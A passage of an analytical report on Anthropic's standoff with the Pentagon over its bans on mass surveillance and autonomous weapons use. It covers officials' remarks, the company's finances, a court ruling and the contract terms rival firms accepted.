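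Demand for Mythos shows how much officials valued its abilities, but not that they accepted Anthropic's restrictions. A team looking for flaws in its own software doesn't need mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the two bans on those uses don't hinder its work.

The administration was also publicly divided, with Lutnick and Michael making conflicting remarks in September. When an Axios reporter asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said, "They've done what we asked," and added that the answer was yes. He did not say what the government had asked for. He most likely meant the security commitments that Anthropic made in June to get its export controls lifted, since there is no report of Commerce asking it to drop a use restriction.

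Curi reported that personality differences under Amodei's leadership had made the clash worse, and that Anthropic had given co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House. That change may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic is not known to have changed either of the two restrictions.

Anthropic's commercial growth made it easier to hold out. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, a small sum for a company valued at $380 billion. The press reported that its revenue was growing in the spring of 2026, and by late October it had filed to sell shares to the public.

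Those figures understate the danger Anthropic faced. The company had forecast losses in the billions, but Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures after about a month. Its growth therefore shows that it could withstand exclusion from the Pentagon, but not that it could have withstood a lasting ban on doing business with any military contractor.

Exclusion also ended whatever influence Anthropic's contract had given it over military AI. The Pentagon moved the work to companies with looser terms on weapons. By refusing, Anthropic avoided taking part in uses it objected to, but it could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another model.

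Its refusal may have influenced the terms its rivals signed. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days, while the dispute was drawing attention to surveillance. But Google reportedly accepted weaker terms eight weeks later, despite its employees' protest, so public attention did not set a minimum standard for the companies that followed.
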